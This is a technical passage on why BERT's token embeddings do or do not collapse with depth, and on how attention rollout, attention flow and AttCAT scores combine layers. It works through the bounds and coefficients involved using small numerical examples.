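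Treating BERT's deeper layers as if they all had the same attention matrix is a reasonable approximation. Shi and colleagues found that the attention matrices of the last eight layers are very similar. They also built a version of BERT in which layers 5 to 12 share one set of attention matrices. It averaged 83.4 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, compared with 83.8 for the original.

In general, though, each layer computes its attention matrix from the current vectors. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that this can make convergence much faster in a network made only of attention layers. As the vectors become more alike, their queries do too. The tokens then distribute their attention in almost the same way and receive almost the same average, which makes them even more alike.

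The proof tracks how far the tokens are from being identical. If X is the matrix whose rows are the token vectors, res(X) is what remains after subtracting from every row the one vector x that fits them all best. (This remainder has nothing to do with the residual connection.) For L layers with one head each,

‖res(output)‖ ≤ (4β/√d)^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖res(X)‖^(3^L)

where β is a limit on the size of the weight matrices and d is the length of the queries. Suppose 4β/√d is 1 and the remainder starts at 0.5. The bound is then 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. With a fixed matrix, as in the example above, the gap would shrink only by the same factor at each step.

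The guarantee holds only under narrow conditions. If the remainder starts at 2 instead, the bound grows to 8 and then 512, so it doesn't show convergence. With H heads per layer, the theorem guarantees convergence when 4βH is less than √d. BERT-base has 12 heads and queries of length 64, so β would have to be below 1/6. Dong and colleagues call this condition pessimistic because their experiments showed collapse in many networks that it doesn't cover.

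### Following the paths through the heads

To extend the proof from one head to many, Dong and colleagues split the network into paths. A path picks one head in each layer. Without residual connections or feed-forward networks, the output is exactly the sum over all paths:

X_L = Σ (P_L ⋯ P₁) X (W₁ ⋯ W_L) + 1bᵀ

Here P_ℓ is the attention matrix of the head chosen in layer ℓ, and W_ℓ is the product of that head's value and output matrices. The last term adds the same vector b to every token. With 12 layers of 12 heads, there are 12¹² paths, or about 8.9 trillion.

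The matrices on the left of X mix tokens together. Those on the right transform every token in the same way, so they can't make identical tokens different again. Each path therefore collapses like a network with a single head, and so does the sum of all the trillions of paths.

Residual connections also let a path skip any layer. The number of paths that use exactly k of BERT-base's 12 layers is then C(12, k) · 12ᵏ, where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers. One path skips every layer and leaves the input unchanged, 144 paths go through one layer, and 9,504 go through two. About three-quarters of all paths use 11 or 12 layers, but Dong and colleagues argue that the model relies mostly on the few short ones, because the long ones lose the differences between tokens.

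They tested this on small trained models with six layers, using one group of paths at a time. Paths through a single layer reached accuracies above 0.8 for memorising labels, 0.6 for sorting letters and 0.65 for a geometry task. Long paths did little better than guessing.

A path through only one layer may use layer 1 or layer 12, so even if short paths dominate in BERT too, that doesn't show that the layers near the input matter most. The decomposition is also exact only for attention. BERT's feed-forward networks and layer normalisation are nonlinear, so its output isn't a simple sum over paths.

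### What keeps BERT from collapsing

Dong and colleagues also tested trained BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, using 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. When they removed the residual connections, the vectors in all three models collapsed rapidly. This is strong evidence that BERT relies on those connections to keep its tokens distinct. But removing them is an extreme intervention, because the later layers then receive inputs unlike any they saw in training.

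The theoretical evidence is weaker than the experimental evidence. Dong and colleagues prove that residual connections can prevent collapse, using the example of networks whose value matrices are all zero. Attention then adds nothing, and the input passes through unchanged. But this example doesn't set a minimum on the differences that remain between words in a trained model, which they leave as an open problem.

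Feed-forward networks can slow the collapse by enlarging small differences between tokens. The bound multiplies the constant 4βH/√d by λ, the largest factor by which a feed-forward network can stretch a difference. When Dong and colleagues removed only the residual connections from BERT, the feed-forward networks didn't seem to help. They caution against concluding much from this result, and expect that retraining the model would slow the convergence.

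The breakdown by Mickus and colleagues also showed that feed-forward networks contribute more than attention to BERT's embeddings at most layers. These networks don't mix positions, so their larger contribution helps explain why attention's averaging across positions doesn't dominate.

### The dispute over layer normalisation

Dong and colleagues conclude that layer normalisation "plays no role" in collapse. Their argument concerns rank, the number of independent directions among the token vectors. When every token has the same vector, the rank is 1, and layer normalisation can't raise it.

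Shi and colleagues object that rank is too crude a measure. A step can make tokens much more alike without changing the rank. For example, two vectors at right angles have rank 2 and a cosine of 0, while (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) also have rank 2 but a cosine of 0.99995.

Normalisation can shrink the difference between two tokens. Suppose their vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and attention adds (1, 1) to both. The residual connection preserves the original difference, so the results, (2, 1) and (1, 2), are still 1.41 apart. But both vectors are now longer, and the large component they share has raised their cosine from 0 to 0.8. Rescaling them to length 1, roughly what layer normalisation does, reduces the distance to 0.63. If this happens at every layer, the original difference keeps shrinking.

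Shi and colleagues turn this into a condition. Let D be the distance between a layer's token vectors and the nearest set of identical vectors. They prove that each BERT layer multiplies D by at most

v = (1 + s²)(1 + √λ · h · s) / (σ₁σ₂)

where s is the most that any weight matrix can stretch a vector, h is the number of heads, and λ (unrelated to the stretching factor above) depends on how well the attention matrices preserve differences between tokens. The two normalisation steps divide by standard deviations, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the smallest of these. If v is below 1, the tokens must move closer together. If it is 1 or more, they may or may not.

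To check the condition on fine-tuned BERT models, Shi and colleagues assumed that s is small enough to ignore, so that v is below 1 whenever σ₁σ₂ is above 1. In the last layer, σ₁σ₂ was above 1 for every example in STS-B, a test of sentence similarity, but only for some examples in the question-answering and grammar datasets.

Ignoring s makes the condition much easier to meet. With 12 heads, s = 0.1 and λ = 1, the numerator is 2.2, so σ₁σ₂ would have to exceed 2.2 instead of 1. The check also covers only one layer. BERT scored 88.8 out of 100 on STS-B, the dataset where Shi and colleagues consider over-smoothing serious, so any convergence did not keep it from doing the task well.

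The two groups are partly answering different questions. Dong and colleagues are right that normalisation can't separate tokens that have become identical, but it does affect how quickly tokens converge, as Shi and colleagues argue.

### Random weights and trained weights

BERT normalises after it adds the residual connection, a design called post-norm. Many newer models normalise the input to each step instead (pre-norm). Several studies show that post-norm models are prone to collapse, but most of the mathematics describes them before training, when the weights are random.

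Yu and Zhang (2023), in *Why "classic" Transformers are shallow and how to make them go deep*, built 100-layer versions of BERT and ALBERT with random weights. They measured the share of the vectors' total squared length that remains when each vector is replaced by their mean. In the two-token example, this share rises from 0.5 for (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 0.9 for (2, 1) and (1, 2). In both models, it approached 1 as depth increased, even with residual connections.

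Yu and Zhang also proved that, with random weights, attention and the residual connection together increase this share on average. Attention keeps what the tokens have in common and averages away much of what distinguishes them. Suppose the shared part starts at 0.90 and the rest at 0.10, and attention doubles the shared part but adds nothing to the rest. The new share is 1.80/1.90, or about 0.95. Under standard settings, the gap between the share and 1 eventually halves at each layer.

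*Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to models that generate text, using a 48-layer model in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. At random initial weights, attention is close to a plain average over those tokens. Subtracting that average from the attention matrices removed most of the growth in similarity. The feed-forward networks reduced similarity slightly.

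Wang and colleagues also followed the model through training and found that whether it collapsed depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. At 0.0006, it trained for 40,000 steps without collapsing. At 0.0008, it collapsed at around step 2,644, and the training signal reaching the early layers then became too weak to reverse the collapse. A tendency to collapse at the start of training therefore doesn't determine how the trained model behaves.

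*KiteNorm* (2026) describes a related measure, token correlation, that has the same restriction. It averages over random initial weights, so it describes the design and not any one trained model. Learned weights can do things that random weights don't do on average, such as making attention subtract a component that all the tokens share.

### What this means for BERT-base

In BERT-base before fine-tuning, vectors from all texts point in increasingly similar directions up to layer 11, mainly because of one dimension. The words within a sentence probably also become somewhat more alike in the other dimensions, but they do not converge to one vector.

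BERT's training task makes full convergence implausible. The model can fill two gaps in a sentence with different words, but identical final vectors would force it to make the same prediction for both. Wang and colleagues found this failure in their collapsed models, which could do no better than predict every word according to its overall frequency. Brunner and colleagues recovered most input tokens from layer 12, which also counts against convergence.

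It is less certain whether words become more alike with depth in fine-tuned classifiers, because nothing in their training stops the last-layer vectors not used for classification from becoming alike. The layer-by-layer curves from Goyal and colleagues and Shi and colleagues don't settle the question because both use raw cosines.

Abnar and Zuidema's remark about deeper embeddings is right if it means that facts about the whole sentence, such as its sentiment, are available at many positions. But that doesn't make the positions interchangeable. In BERT-base their vectors still differ in the deep layers, so it matters which positions a deep layer attends to. If the vectors were identical, the attention weights would make no difference, because every weighted average of them would be the same vector.

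## How does attention rollout combine layers, and what is lost as layers are added?

Attention rollout scores may not stay distinct, even though BERT-base keeps the embeddings of a text distinct. Rollout uses only the attention matrices, and multiplying many of them together can lose differences that the network preserves.

### From attention weights to scores for the input

An attention weight in layer 9 applies to a position's layer-8 vector, which already mixes information from many words. To score the words themselves, Abnar and Zuidema trace the weights back to the input one layer at a time.

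They first average a layer's attention matrices over its heads, which gives a single matrix A. Then they account for the residual connection. If V is the matrix of token vectors entering the layer, attention adds AV to it, so the result is V + AV = (A + I)V. Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of A + I sums to two, so they divide by two:

Ã = ½A + ½I

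Row i of Ã estimates how much of position i's new vector comes from each position in the layer below. At least half always comes from position i itself. The rollout is the product of these matrices, from the last layer down to the first:

R = Ã₁₂ Ã₁₁ ⋯ Ã₁

For a classifier that uses only the [CLS] vector, the scores are the [CLS] row of R. They are never negative and sum to one.

The formula V + AV leaves out the value and output matrices, layer normalisation and the feed-forward network. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge many simplifying assumptions. The most important is that each layer blends the input tokens in proportion to the attention weights.

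Consider a two-layer model with three tokens: [CLS], "not" and "like". In layer 1, "like" gives 0.7 of its attention to "not". In layer 2, [CLS] gives 0.2 to itself, 0.2 to "not" and 0.6 to "like". This table lists the rows of Ã for each layer and of their product, with the numbers in the order [CLS], "not", "like":

| Row | Ã, layer 1 | Ã, layer 2 | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.505, 0.245, 0.250 |
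| "not" | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.160, 0.640, 0.200 |
| "like" | 0.05, 0.35, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.70 | 0.205, 0.345, 0.450 |

In layer 2, [CLS] attends three times as much to "like" as to "not". Rollout still gives the two words almost the same score, because the "like" vector entering layer 2 already contains a good deal of "not".

### Rollout as a sum over paths

The score of 0.245 for "not" is the sum of three routes to the final [CLS] vector. The route through the [CLS] position in layer 1 contributes 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06. The route through "not" contributes 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.08, and the route through "like" contributes 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105. For any number of layers, matrix multiplication takes the product of the weights along each route and adds up these products, so it covers the 8.6 billion routes in the eight-token sentence without listing them.

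*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) groups the paths by how many times they go through attention. Multiplying out twelve factors of ½A + ½I gives 2¹² = 4,096 equally weighted terms, because each layer contributes either its attention matrix or the identity. One term skips attention in every layer, 12 use it once, and 924 use it six times.

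About 85% of the weight is on terms with four to eight attention steps, and only 0.3% is on terms with a single step. These proportions follow from the ½ in the formula, so they are the same for every text and every 12-layer model. The decomposition by Dong and colleagues counts each of the 12 heads separately, so most of its paths use 11 or 12 layers. Rollout averages the heads first, so its typical path is shorter.

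### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which uses the same matrices but treats each weight as a capacity. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the final [CLS] vector without exceeding any capacity. A single path can carry only as much as the smallest weight along it, rather than the product of its weights.

In the example, the three routes for "not" can carry 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which gives a score of 0.5. The score for "like" is also 0.5, and [CLS] gets 0.75. Unlike rollout scores, these don't sum to one. We can add the minimums here because no two routes share a step. In deeper networks routes overlap, and a maximum-flow algorithm has to avoid counting the same capacity twice.

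Rollout reduces the weight of long paths much more than attention flow does. A path with twelve steps, each with a weight of 0.5, has a total weight of 0.0002 in rollout but can carry 0.5 in attention flow. In Abnar and Zuidema's examples, flow spread the scores over a set of important tokens, while rollout was more sharply focused.

Flow is also much slower. For d layers and n tokens, the time grows with d²n⁴, compared with dn² for rollout. With 12 layers and 128 tokens, these formulas give about 39 billion and 200,000, ignoring constant factors. Doubling the length of the text makes rollout four times as slow and flow 16 times as slow. (The figure for rollout applies to a single row, such as the one for [CLS]. The full matrix takes longer.)

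### How well the scores matched other measures

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small encoder with six layers and eight heads. Given the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", the model predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural, and it was right 96% of the time. They used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the [CLS] scores at each layer with blank-out scores for 2,000 test sentences. At layer 3, for example, rollout and flow combine layers 1 to 3, while raw attention uses only layer 3.

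| Average correlation with blank-out | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, rollout and flow score much higher than raw attention. The gap is smaller when the reference is the input gradient, with rollout at 0.54, flow at 0.61 and raw attention at 0.46. Results vary a lot between sentences, with standard deviations from 0.22 to 0.52 for blank-out.

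The most surprising result is in the first column, where raw attention in layer 1 has a correlation of 0.69 and so ranks the words about as well as rollout through all six layers. Rollout at layer 1 scores only 0.32, even though it differs from raw attention only in the added identity matrix. In the [CLS] row, adding the identity and halving the result leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged but raises the score of [CLS] itself to at least 0.5. The whole drop must therefore come from [CLS] moving to the top of the ranking.

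One misplaced token can lower the correlation that much in a short sentence. If a ranking of ten tokens is perfect except that the lowest token has moved to the top, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.45. The part of the [CLS] score that comes directly from the identity matrices halves with every layer, to 1/64 after six. So some of rollout's improvement from 0.32 to 0.71 probably comes from the drop in this artificially high [CLS] score rather than from better tracing of the words.

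The evidence from BERT's family is much weaker. Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with input gradients for 100 film reviews, using DistilBERT, a six-layer model trained to imitate BERT, after it had been fine-tuned to classify such reviews. At the last layer, the average correlation was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, and no method scored above 0.14 at any layer they reported. Gradients are an imperfect reference, so these low correlations don't prove that the scores are wrong. But the correlation of 0.71, which people might take as a reason to trust rollout on BERT, comes from a much smaller model and a single grammatical task.

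They also tried two sentences on BERT itself. In "Mary convinced John of her love", they hid the pronoun and had the model predict "his" or "her". It predicted "her", but rollout from the hidden position gave more weight to "John". Only flow gave more weight to "Mary". In the other sentence, rollout and flow both agreed with the prediction. Two sentences can only illustrate the methods, and the test assumes that the model based its prediction on the matching name.

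### Measuring how alike the rows are

Each row of the rollout matrix is a list of scores for one position. As we add layers, these lists tend to become alike, and in the three-token example the rollout rows already differ less than the rows of either layer. The Dobrushin coefficient measures the largest remaining difference:

κ(P) = ½ · maxᵢ,ₖ Σⱼ |Pᵢⱼ − Pₖⱼ|

The coefficient is 0 if all rows are equal and 1 if two of them have no overlap. In layer 1 of the example, the rows for [CLS] and "like" differ most. Their entries differ by 0.75, 0.25 and 0.50, which add up to 1.5, and the coefficient is half of that, 0.75. It is 0.6 for layer 2 and 0.395 for the rollout.

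The coefficient κ limits how much of the difference between tokens can remain after mixing. Suppose each token is a single number. Any two rows of P share at least 1 − κ of their weight, and this shared weight contributes the same amount to both results, so only the rest can make them differ. The gap between the largest and smallest numbers therefore shrinks to at most κ times its previous size. The matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), used earlier to show how averaging removes differences, has a coefficient of 0.3, so the gap shrank by 70% at every step.

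A second matrix then shrinks whatever gap the first one left, so the coefficients multiply:

κ(P₂P₁) ≤ κ(P₂) · κ(P₁)

This is only an upper bound. In the example it gives 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and the true value is 0.395.

### What a small coefficient means for the scores

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, applied this theory to rollout. Let v be the average of the n rows of R. They prove that

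κ(R) ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢⱼ − vⱼ| ≤ 2(1 − 1/n) · κ(R)

The second inequality follows because the difference between row i and v is the average of the differences between row i and each of the n rows. One of these differences is row i minus itself, which is zero. In each of the other n − 1, the absolute values of the entries sum to at most 2κ. So if the coefficient κ is 0.01, the absolute differences between the entries of any row and those of v sum to less than 0.02.

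The common row v need not be uniform. The coefficient is 0 if every row gives the same weight to all tokens, but also if every row puts all its weight on the first token. A rollout whose rows have become equal can therefore still rank the words of a text, even with large differences in weight.

Rollout loses the difference between positions as layers are added, so [CLS] ends up with the same list of scores as "movie" or the full stop. This may be harmless in a classifier that reads only [CLS], if the shared list happens to be the right one for [CLS]. But it is a problem in a model that labels every word, such as one that picks out names, because rollout would give the same explanation for every label.

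### How quickly the rows become alike

For a single layer, Biccari and colleagues use the bound

κ(½A + ½I) ≤ ½(1 + κ(A))

and multiply it over the layers. The result depends heavily on the attention matrices. If each of 12 layers has κ(A) = 0.5, the rollout's coefficient can be at most 0.75¹², or about 0.03. If each has κ(A) = 0.95, the limit is 0.74, which says very little. In long texts, the identity keeps each layer's own coefficient above a floor close to one half. For 12 layers, the bound can therefore never guarantee a value much below 0.0002.

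They also measured the coefficient directly. Their models estimate a person's age from 72 variables, mostly from blood tests, with one token for each variable. For every depth, they averaged the rollout matrices over the test set and computed the coefficient of the average:

| Layers in the model | Dobrushin coefficient of the average rollout |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.047 |
| 7 | 0.012 |
| 11 | 0.00076 |
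| 20 | 0.0000015 |

The coefficient roughly halves with each additional layer, and the rollout of a 20-layer model has almost identical rows. Yet that model works as well as one with three layers, and at every depth the models explain between 68% and 70% of the variation in age.

The common row differed more from a uniform one in trained models than in models with random weights, so it reflects something about training. But it was a poor guide to the predictions. Biccari and colleagues compared the column totals of the rollout with scores from a gradient-based attribution method. On average, the two methods shared half or more of their six top variables, but the correlation between the full rankings was close to zero. They describe rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads, not as a faithful explanation of the model.

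### When the bound for a layer is exact

The bound on a single layer can be far above the true coefficient. Suppose each of two tokens gives all its attention to the other. Their rows in A have no overlap, so κ(A) is 1 and the bound is also 1. But after we add the identity and halve, both rows become (½, ½), and the true coefficient is 0.

Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, worked out exactly when this can't happen. The bound is exact if and only if, among the pairs of tokens i and j whose rows differ most, there is one with

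Aᵢᵢ ≥ Aⱼᵢ and Aⱼⱼ ≥ Aᵢⱼ

The condition means that each of the two tokens attends to itself at least as much as the other attends to it. The weight that the identity adds to the diagonal then only widens the difference between the two rows. Random matrices meet the condition only 24–30% of the time.

Trained language models almost always meet this condition when the special tokens at the start and end are removed from the matrices. Rola ran 512 passages of 128 tokens through DistilBERT and RoBERTa-base, which has 12 layers like BERT-base. Without the special tokens, the condition held for 6,125 of 6,144 combinations of passage and layer in RoBERTa and for all 3,072 in DistilBERT. With them, it held for 90% in RoBERTa and 97% in DistilBERT. Nearly all of the failures in RoBERTa were in layers 9 and 12.

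A special token can break the condition when it receives a lot of attention. If a word attends more to the end marker than the marker attends to itself, and their two rows differ more than any other pair, the bound is no longer exact. Rola doesn't establish why this happens in some layers and not in others.

The coefficient of a product is often much smaller than the product of the coefficients, so multiplying the layers' bounds can overestimate the coefficient of the whole rollout even when each bound is exact. Rola measured both for DINOv2, a family of image models whose tokens are patches of a picture. In the 24-layer version, the layer-by-layer bound was exact for nearly every image and layer. The product of the bounds averaged 0.065, while the coefficient of the average rollout was 0.0022, about 30 times smaller.

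### A collapse that the network doesn't undergo

People use DINOv2's patch vectors to outline objects and estimate the distance to each point in a picture, which requires the vectors to differ between patches. If the model mixed its patches as rollout assumes, however, a coefficient of 0.0022 would mean that all of them had nearly the same vector.

The 0.0022 figure probably overstates the collapse for a single image, because Rola averaged the rollouts of 512 images before computing it. Averaging can only lower the coefficient. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) has a coefficient of 0.8, and so does the one with the rows swapped, but their average has two equal rows and a coefficient of 0. The 12-layer DINOv2 model closest in size to BERT-base had a coefficient of 0.075, also after averaging.

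Even so, the mismatch between rollout and network is real, and the two-token example shows how it can arise. Let the tokens be 10 and 0, and let each give half its attention to the other. Rollout predicts 7.5 and 2.5, so the gap halves. In the network, the value and output matrices first transform what attention collects. Suppose they simply multiply it by some number:

- If the number is 1, attention adds 5 to both tokens, which gives 15 and 5. Halving these yields the rollout prediction.
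- If the number is −1, attention subtracts 5 from both, which gives 5 and −5. The gap is as large as before, and the component that the tokens shared has disappeared.

Rollout produces the same result in both cases because it uses only the attention weights. It can represent attention as blending tokens, but not as subtracting what they have in common. It also ignores the feed-forward networks, which can enlarge small differences between tokens.

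The fixed weight of one half is another source of error. After 12 layers, the path that skips attention at every layer carries only 1/4,096 of the total weight. If attention were spread evenly over a text of 53 tokens, the average length in the examples that Brunner and colleagues used, rollout would attribute just 1.9% of each final vector to the token at its own position. Using BERT-base's gradients, they estimated a median of 10.7%. The comparison is rough because real attention isn't even, but it suggests that rollout mixes the tokens too thoroughly.

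Studies of models that generate text have found similar results. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) analysed networks in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. They proved that, under certain limits on the weights, rollout with any fixed share for attention eventually puts all the weight on the first token as layers are added. In ten such models with 28 to 80 layers, standard rollout scores were far from the influence measured with gradients. Replacing the fixed half with shares measured in each layer reduced the average distance from 0.60 to 0.09.

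Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard (2026), in *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis*, found a similar mismatch in a small text encoder they trained to sort news articles. They multiplied attention matrices from randomly chosen layers and heads. As they added factors, the product approached a matrix of rank one, which for attention matrices means all rows are equal. But the network's token vectors didn't collapse as long as the residual connections were in place. Unlike rollout, these products contain no identity matrices, so they should collapse faster.

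### What is known about BERT

Nobody seems to have published a Dobrushin coefficient for BERT's rollout. Rola tested RoBERTa and DistilBERT, but only to see whether the bound is exact, and didn't report a rollout coefficient for either. The closest measurement on BERT itself is by Dong and colleagues, who found that the embeddings collapse when the residual connections are removed. They measured the embeddings of this altered network, not the rollout of the normal one.

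BERT's attention patterns give a reason to expect the rows to become alike. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reports that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP]. If every position gave at least half of its attention to the same [SEP] token in those five layers, any two rows of A would share at least half their weight. κ(A) would then be at most 0.5, and the five layers together would shrink the differences to at most 0.75⁵, or 24%, of their earlier size. The published figure is an average over positions and heads, so it doesn't guarantee this.

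Much of the attention on [SEP] may have little effect on the output. *What Does BERT Look At?* also reports that, from layer 5 onwards, the gradients with respect to this attention are very small. This fits the theory that heads attend to [SEP] when their function doesn't apply. Pascual and colleagues found general context in the [SEP] vector, so the attention may still carry information, but small changes in its weight make little difference to the output. Rollout counts these weights the same as any others.

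Liang and colleagues looked at rollout matrices from a range of language models and found the pattern we would expect. Nearly all the weight was on a few unimportant tokens, and the matrices looked similar for different texts. They then tested how much grammatical information the matrices contain. For each model, they trained a separate network to work out which word every other word in a sentence depends on, using only a matrix derived from attention. For BERT-base, these were the shares of words that it attached correctly:

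| Input to the parser | Words attached correctly |
|---|---|
| Full rollout | 46.2% |
| Paths with one attention step | 81.3% |
| Paths with two attention steps | 72.9% |
| Paths with three attention steps | 66.4% |

The parser has to tell the rows of the matrix apart to attach each word correctly. Its accuracy falls as the number of attention steps grows, and is lowest for the full rollout, where most of the weight is on paths with four to eight steps. Part of the drop could occur because a few very large entries may make the matrix harder for the parser to learn from. Still, this is the most direct evidence from BERT-base that the full rollout obscures which word attended to which, and that shorter paths through the same attention matrices retain much more of this information.

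## Does rollout really suppress the shallow layers?

The full rollout can obscure which word attended to which and still depend heavily on the shallow layers. Qiang and colleagues make the stronger claim that weak scores in the deep layers wipe out strong scores from the shallow layers when rollout multiplies them together. They link this to Abnar and Zuidema's remark that deeper embeddings may carry similar information, but Abnar and Zuidema made that remark as part of a different argument.

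### How the claim changed

Abnar and Zuidema examined their six-layer model's raw attention on three sentences. The weights were almost uniform above layer 3 in all three, which prompted their remark. They concluded that raw attention in a deep layer reveals little about the input, so the remark was originally an argument for tracing the weights back with rollout.

Rollout also picked out relevant words in this model. In "the article on NNP large systems", where NNP stands for a proper noun, the model correctly predicted a singular verb. Changing "article" to "articles" flipped the prediction. Rollout gave relatively high weights to "article" and to "systems", a plural noun that could mislead the model. Abnar and Zuidema also noticed that rollout's patterns became more distinctive in the higher layers, where raw attention no longer had distinctive patterns.

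Uniform attention is weak evidence of similar embeddings in any case. Identical embeddings make attention uniform, because every token has the same key, but very different embeddings can also produce nearly uniform attention. If the softmax inputs all lie between −0.1 and 0.1, no token can get more than 1.22 times the weight of another, even if the embeddings are at right angles.

Qiang and colleagues raise two separate objections to rollout. They argue that it cancels out the accumulated scores because attention is almost uniform in some deep layers. They also argue that the scores from their own method, AttCAT, are tiny in the last two layers, so multiplying by them shrinks the scores from all the earlier layers. Only the first objection is about attention matrices, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

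Later papers repeat parts of the complaint. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) warns that rollout may produce "noisy" or diffuse results, but does not attribute this to the deep layers hiding the shallow ones. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) presents evidence from BERT in plots that compare how different tokens distribute their attention. The distributions differ considerably in the initial layers, converge in the final ones and form a single cluster in the last layer.

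*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* infers that the token embeddings must become very similar too. That inference is too strong, because BERT's residual connections help keep its tokens distinct. Similar attention distributions needn't be uniform either, since every token could give most of its attention to [SEP].

### AttCAT's impact scores

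AttCAT gives each token an impact score at every layer:

sᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ (∂y/∂hᵢⱼ) · hᵢⱼ

Here hᵢ is the embedding of token i at that layer, y is the score of the predicted class before the softmax, and aᵢ is an attention weight. The sum runs over the 768 dimensions of the embedding. For example, with only two dimensions, an embedding of (2, −1), a gradient of (0.3, 0.1) and an attention weight of 0.2 give 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.10. The score is positive if the token supports the predicted class and negative if it counts against it. Qiang and colleagues add up a token's scores from all 12 layers to get its final score.

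The formula can be read in more than one way, since a token has a row of attention weights rather than a single weight. *Contrast-CAT*, which builds on AttCAT, uses the token's average attention in the layer. Hartog, Krüger and colleagues (2024), in *Using test-time augmentation to investigate explainable AI*, adapted AttCAT to a model that predicts whether molecules cause mutations. In their equations, h is the output of the attention step without the residual connection. The scores therefore depend on the implementation.

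Qiang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a heatmap for "i do not like this movie", which BERT-base classifies as negative. The rows L0 to L11 stand for the 12 layers. These are some of them, along with the two rows that combine all the layers:

| Heatmap row | "i" | "do" | "not" | "like" | "this" | "movie" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.19 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
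| L1 | −0.00 | −0.05 | 0.14 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.11 |
| L2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.05 |
| L7 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.12 | −0.03 | −0.00 | 0.00 |
| L10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.00 | −0.01 | −0.00 |
| L11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.00 |
| Rollout | −0.00 | −0.00 | −0.00 | −0.00 | −0.00 | −0.00 |
| Sum | −0.16 | 0.08 | 0.72 | −0.37 | −0.27 | −0.14 |

The sums look sensible, with "not" as the strongest evidence for a negative review and "like" as the strongest evidence against it. The "Rollout" row is all zeros. Qiang and colleagues conclude that rollout captures essentially no information here, and they attribute this to the deep layers.

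The scores don't fade steadily, though. "Not" still scores 0.12 at L7, almost as much as at L1. Qiang and colleagues count L0 to L9 as the shallower layers, so their claim amounts to saying that the last two layers wipe out the first ten.

This is also only one sentence. Losing the shallow scores is a problem only if they were right, and the sums aren't always so convincing. *Contrast-CAT* reports that AttCAT, applied to BERT-base, failed to pick out "slow" in the review "It is very slow."

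### Multiplying twelve small numbers

Rollout multiplies matrices, but AttCAT produces only one number per token at each layer, so the "Rollout" row seems to be the product of each token's twelve scores. A product is negative when an odd number of its factors are negative, and this rule gives the printed sign for all eight tokens, including [CLS] and [SEP].

For "not", the product of the first three scores is 0.19 × 0.14 × (−0.04), or about −0.001, which already rounds to zero. After ten layers it is about −0.0000000000007, with two layers still to multiply in. Even if "not" had scored 0.19 in every layer, the product would be only 0.000000002, so we would see a row of zeros whatever the deep embeddings looked like.

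Multiplication also gives the same result in any order, so the tiny score at L11 shrinks the product by the same factor as it would at L0. A product like this therefore can't suppress the shallow layers in particular.

A tiny product can still be useful. If one word scores 0.2 in all twelve layers and another scores 0.1, both products are close to zero, but the first is 4,096 times as large, and rescaling would make the difference visible. The signs are a more serious problem. "Not" has one negative score, at L2, which makes its whole product negative, as if the word had counted against the "negative" label. A single score of exactly zero would make the product zero, whatever the word scored in the other layers.

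Abnar and Zuidema's rollout keeps scores from vanishing partly by adding up the weights of the many routes from each input token. Suppose eight tokens spread their attention evenly in all 12 layers, with no residual connections. Each route then has a weight of (1/8)¹², or about 0.00000000001, but 8¹¹ routes lead from each input token to the final [CLS] vector, so each token's score is 1/8.

Rollout also adds the identity matrix at every layer. We can see how much this matters by adding 1 to each of AttCAT's scores before multiplying them. (The factor of ½ would only rescale all the results equally.) Using the rounded numbers in the heatmap, this gives:

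| Token | Sum of the scores | Product of the scores | Product of (1 + score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.72 | −0.00 | 1.95 |
| "do" | 0.08 | −0.00 | 1.08 |
| "movie" | −0.14 | −0.00 | 0.87 |
| "i" | −0.16 | −0.00 | 0.83 |
| "this" | −0.27 | −0.00 | 0.74 |
| "like" | −0.37 | −0.00 | 0.67 |

The last column ranks the words in the same order as the sums because the logarithm of 1 + s is close to s when s is small, which makes the logarithm of the product close to the sum. Multiplying these 1 + s terms would be an odd explanation method, since impact scores aren't shares of anything. But the result shows that multiplication can preserve the shallow scores as long as each layer also passes on what it received.

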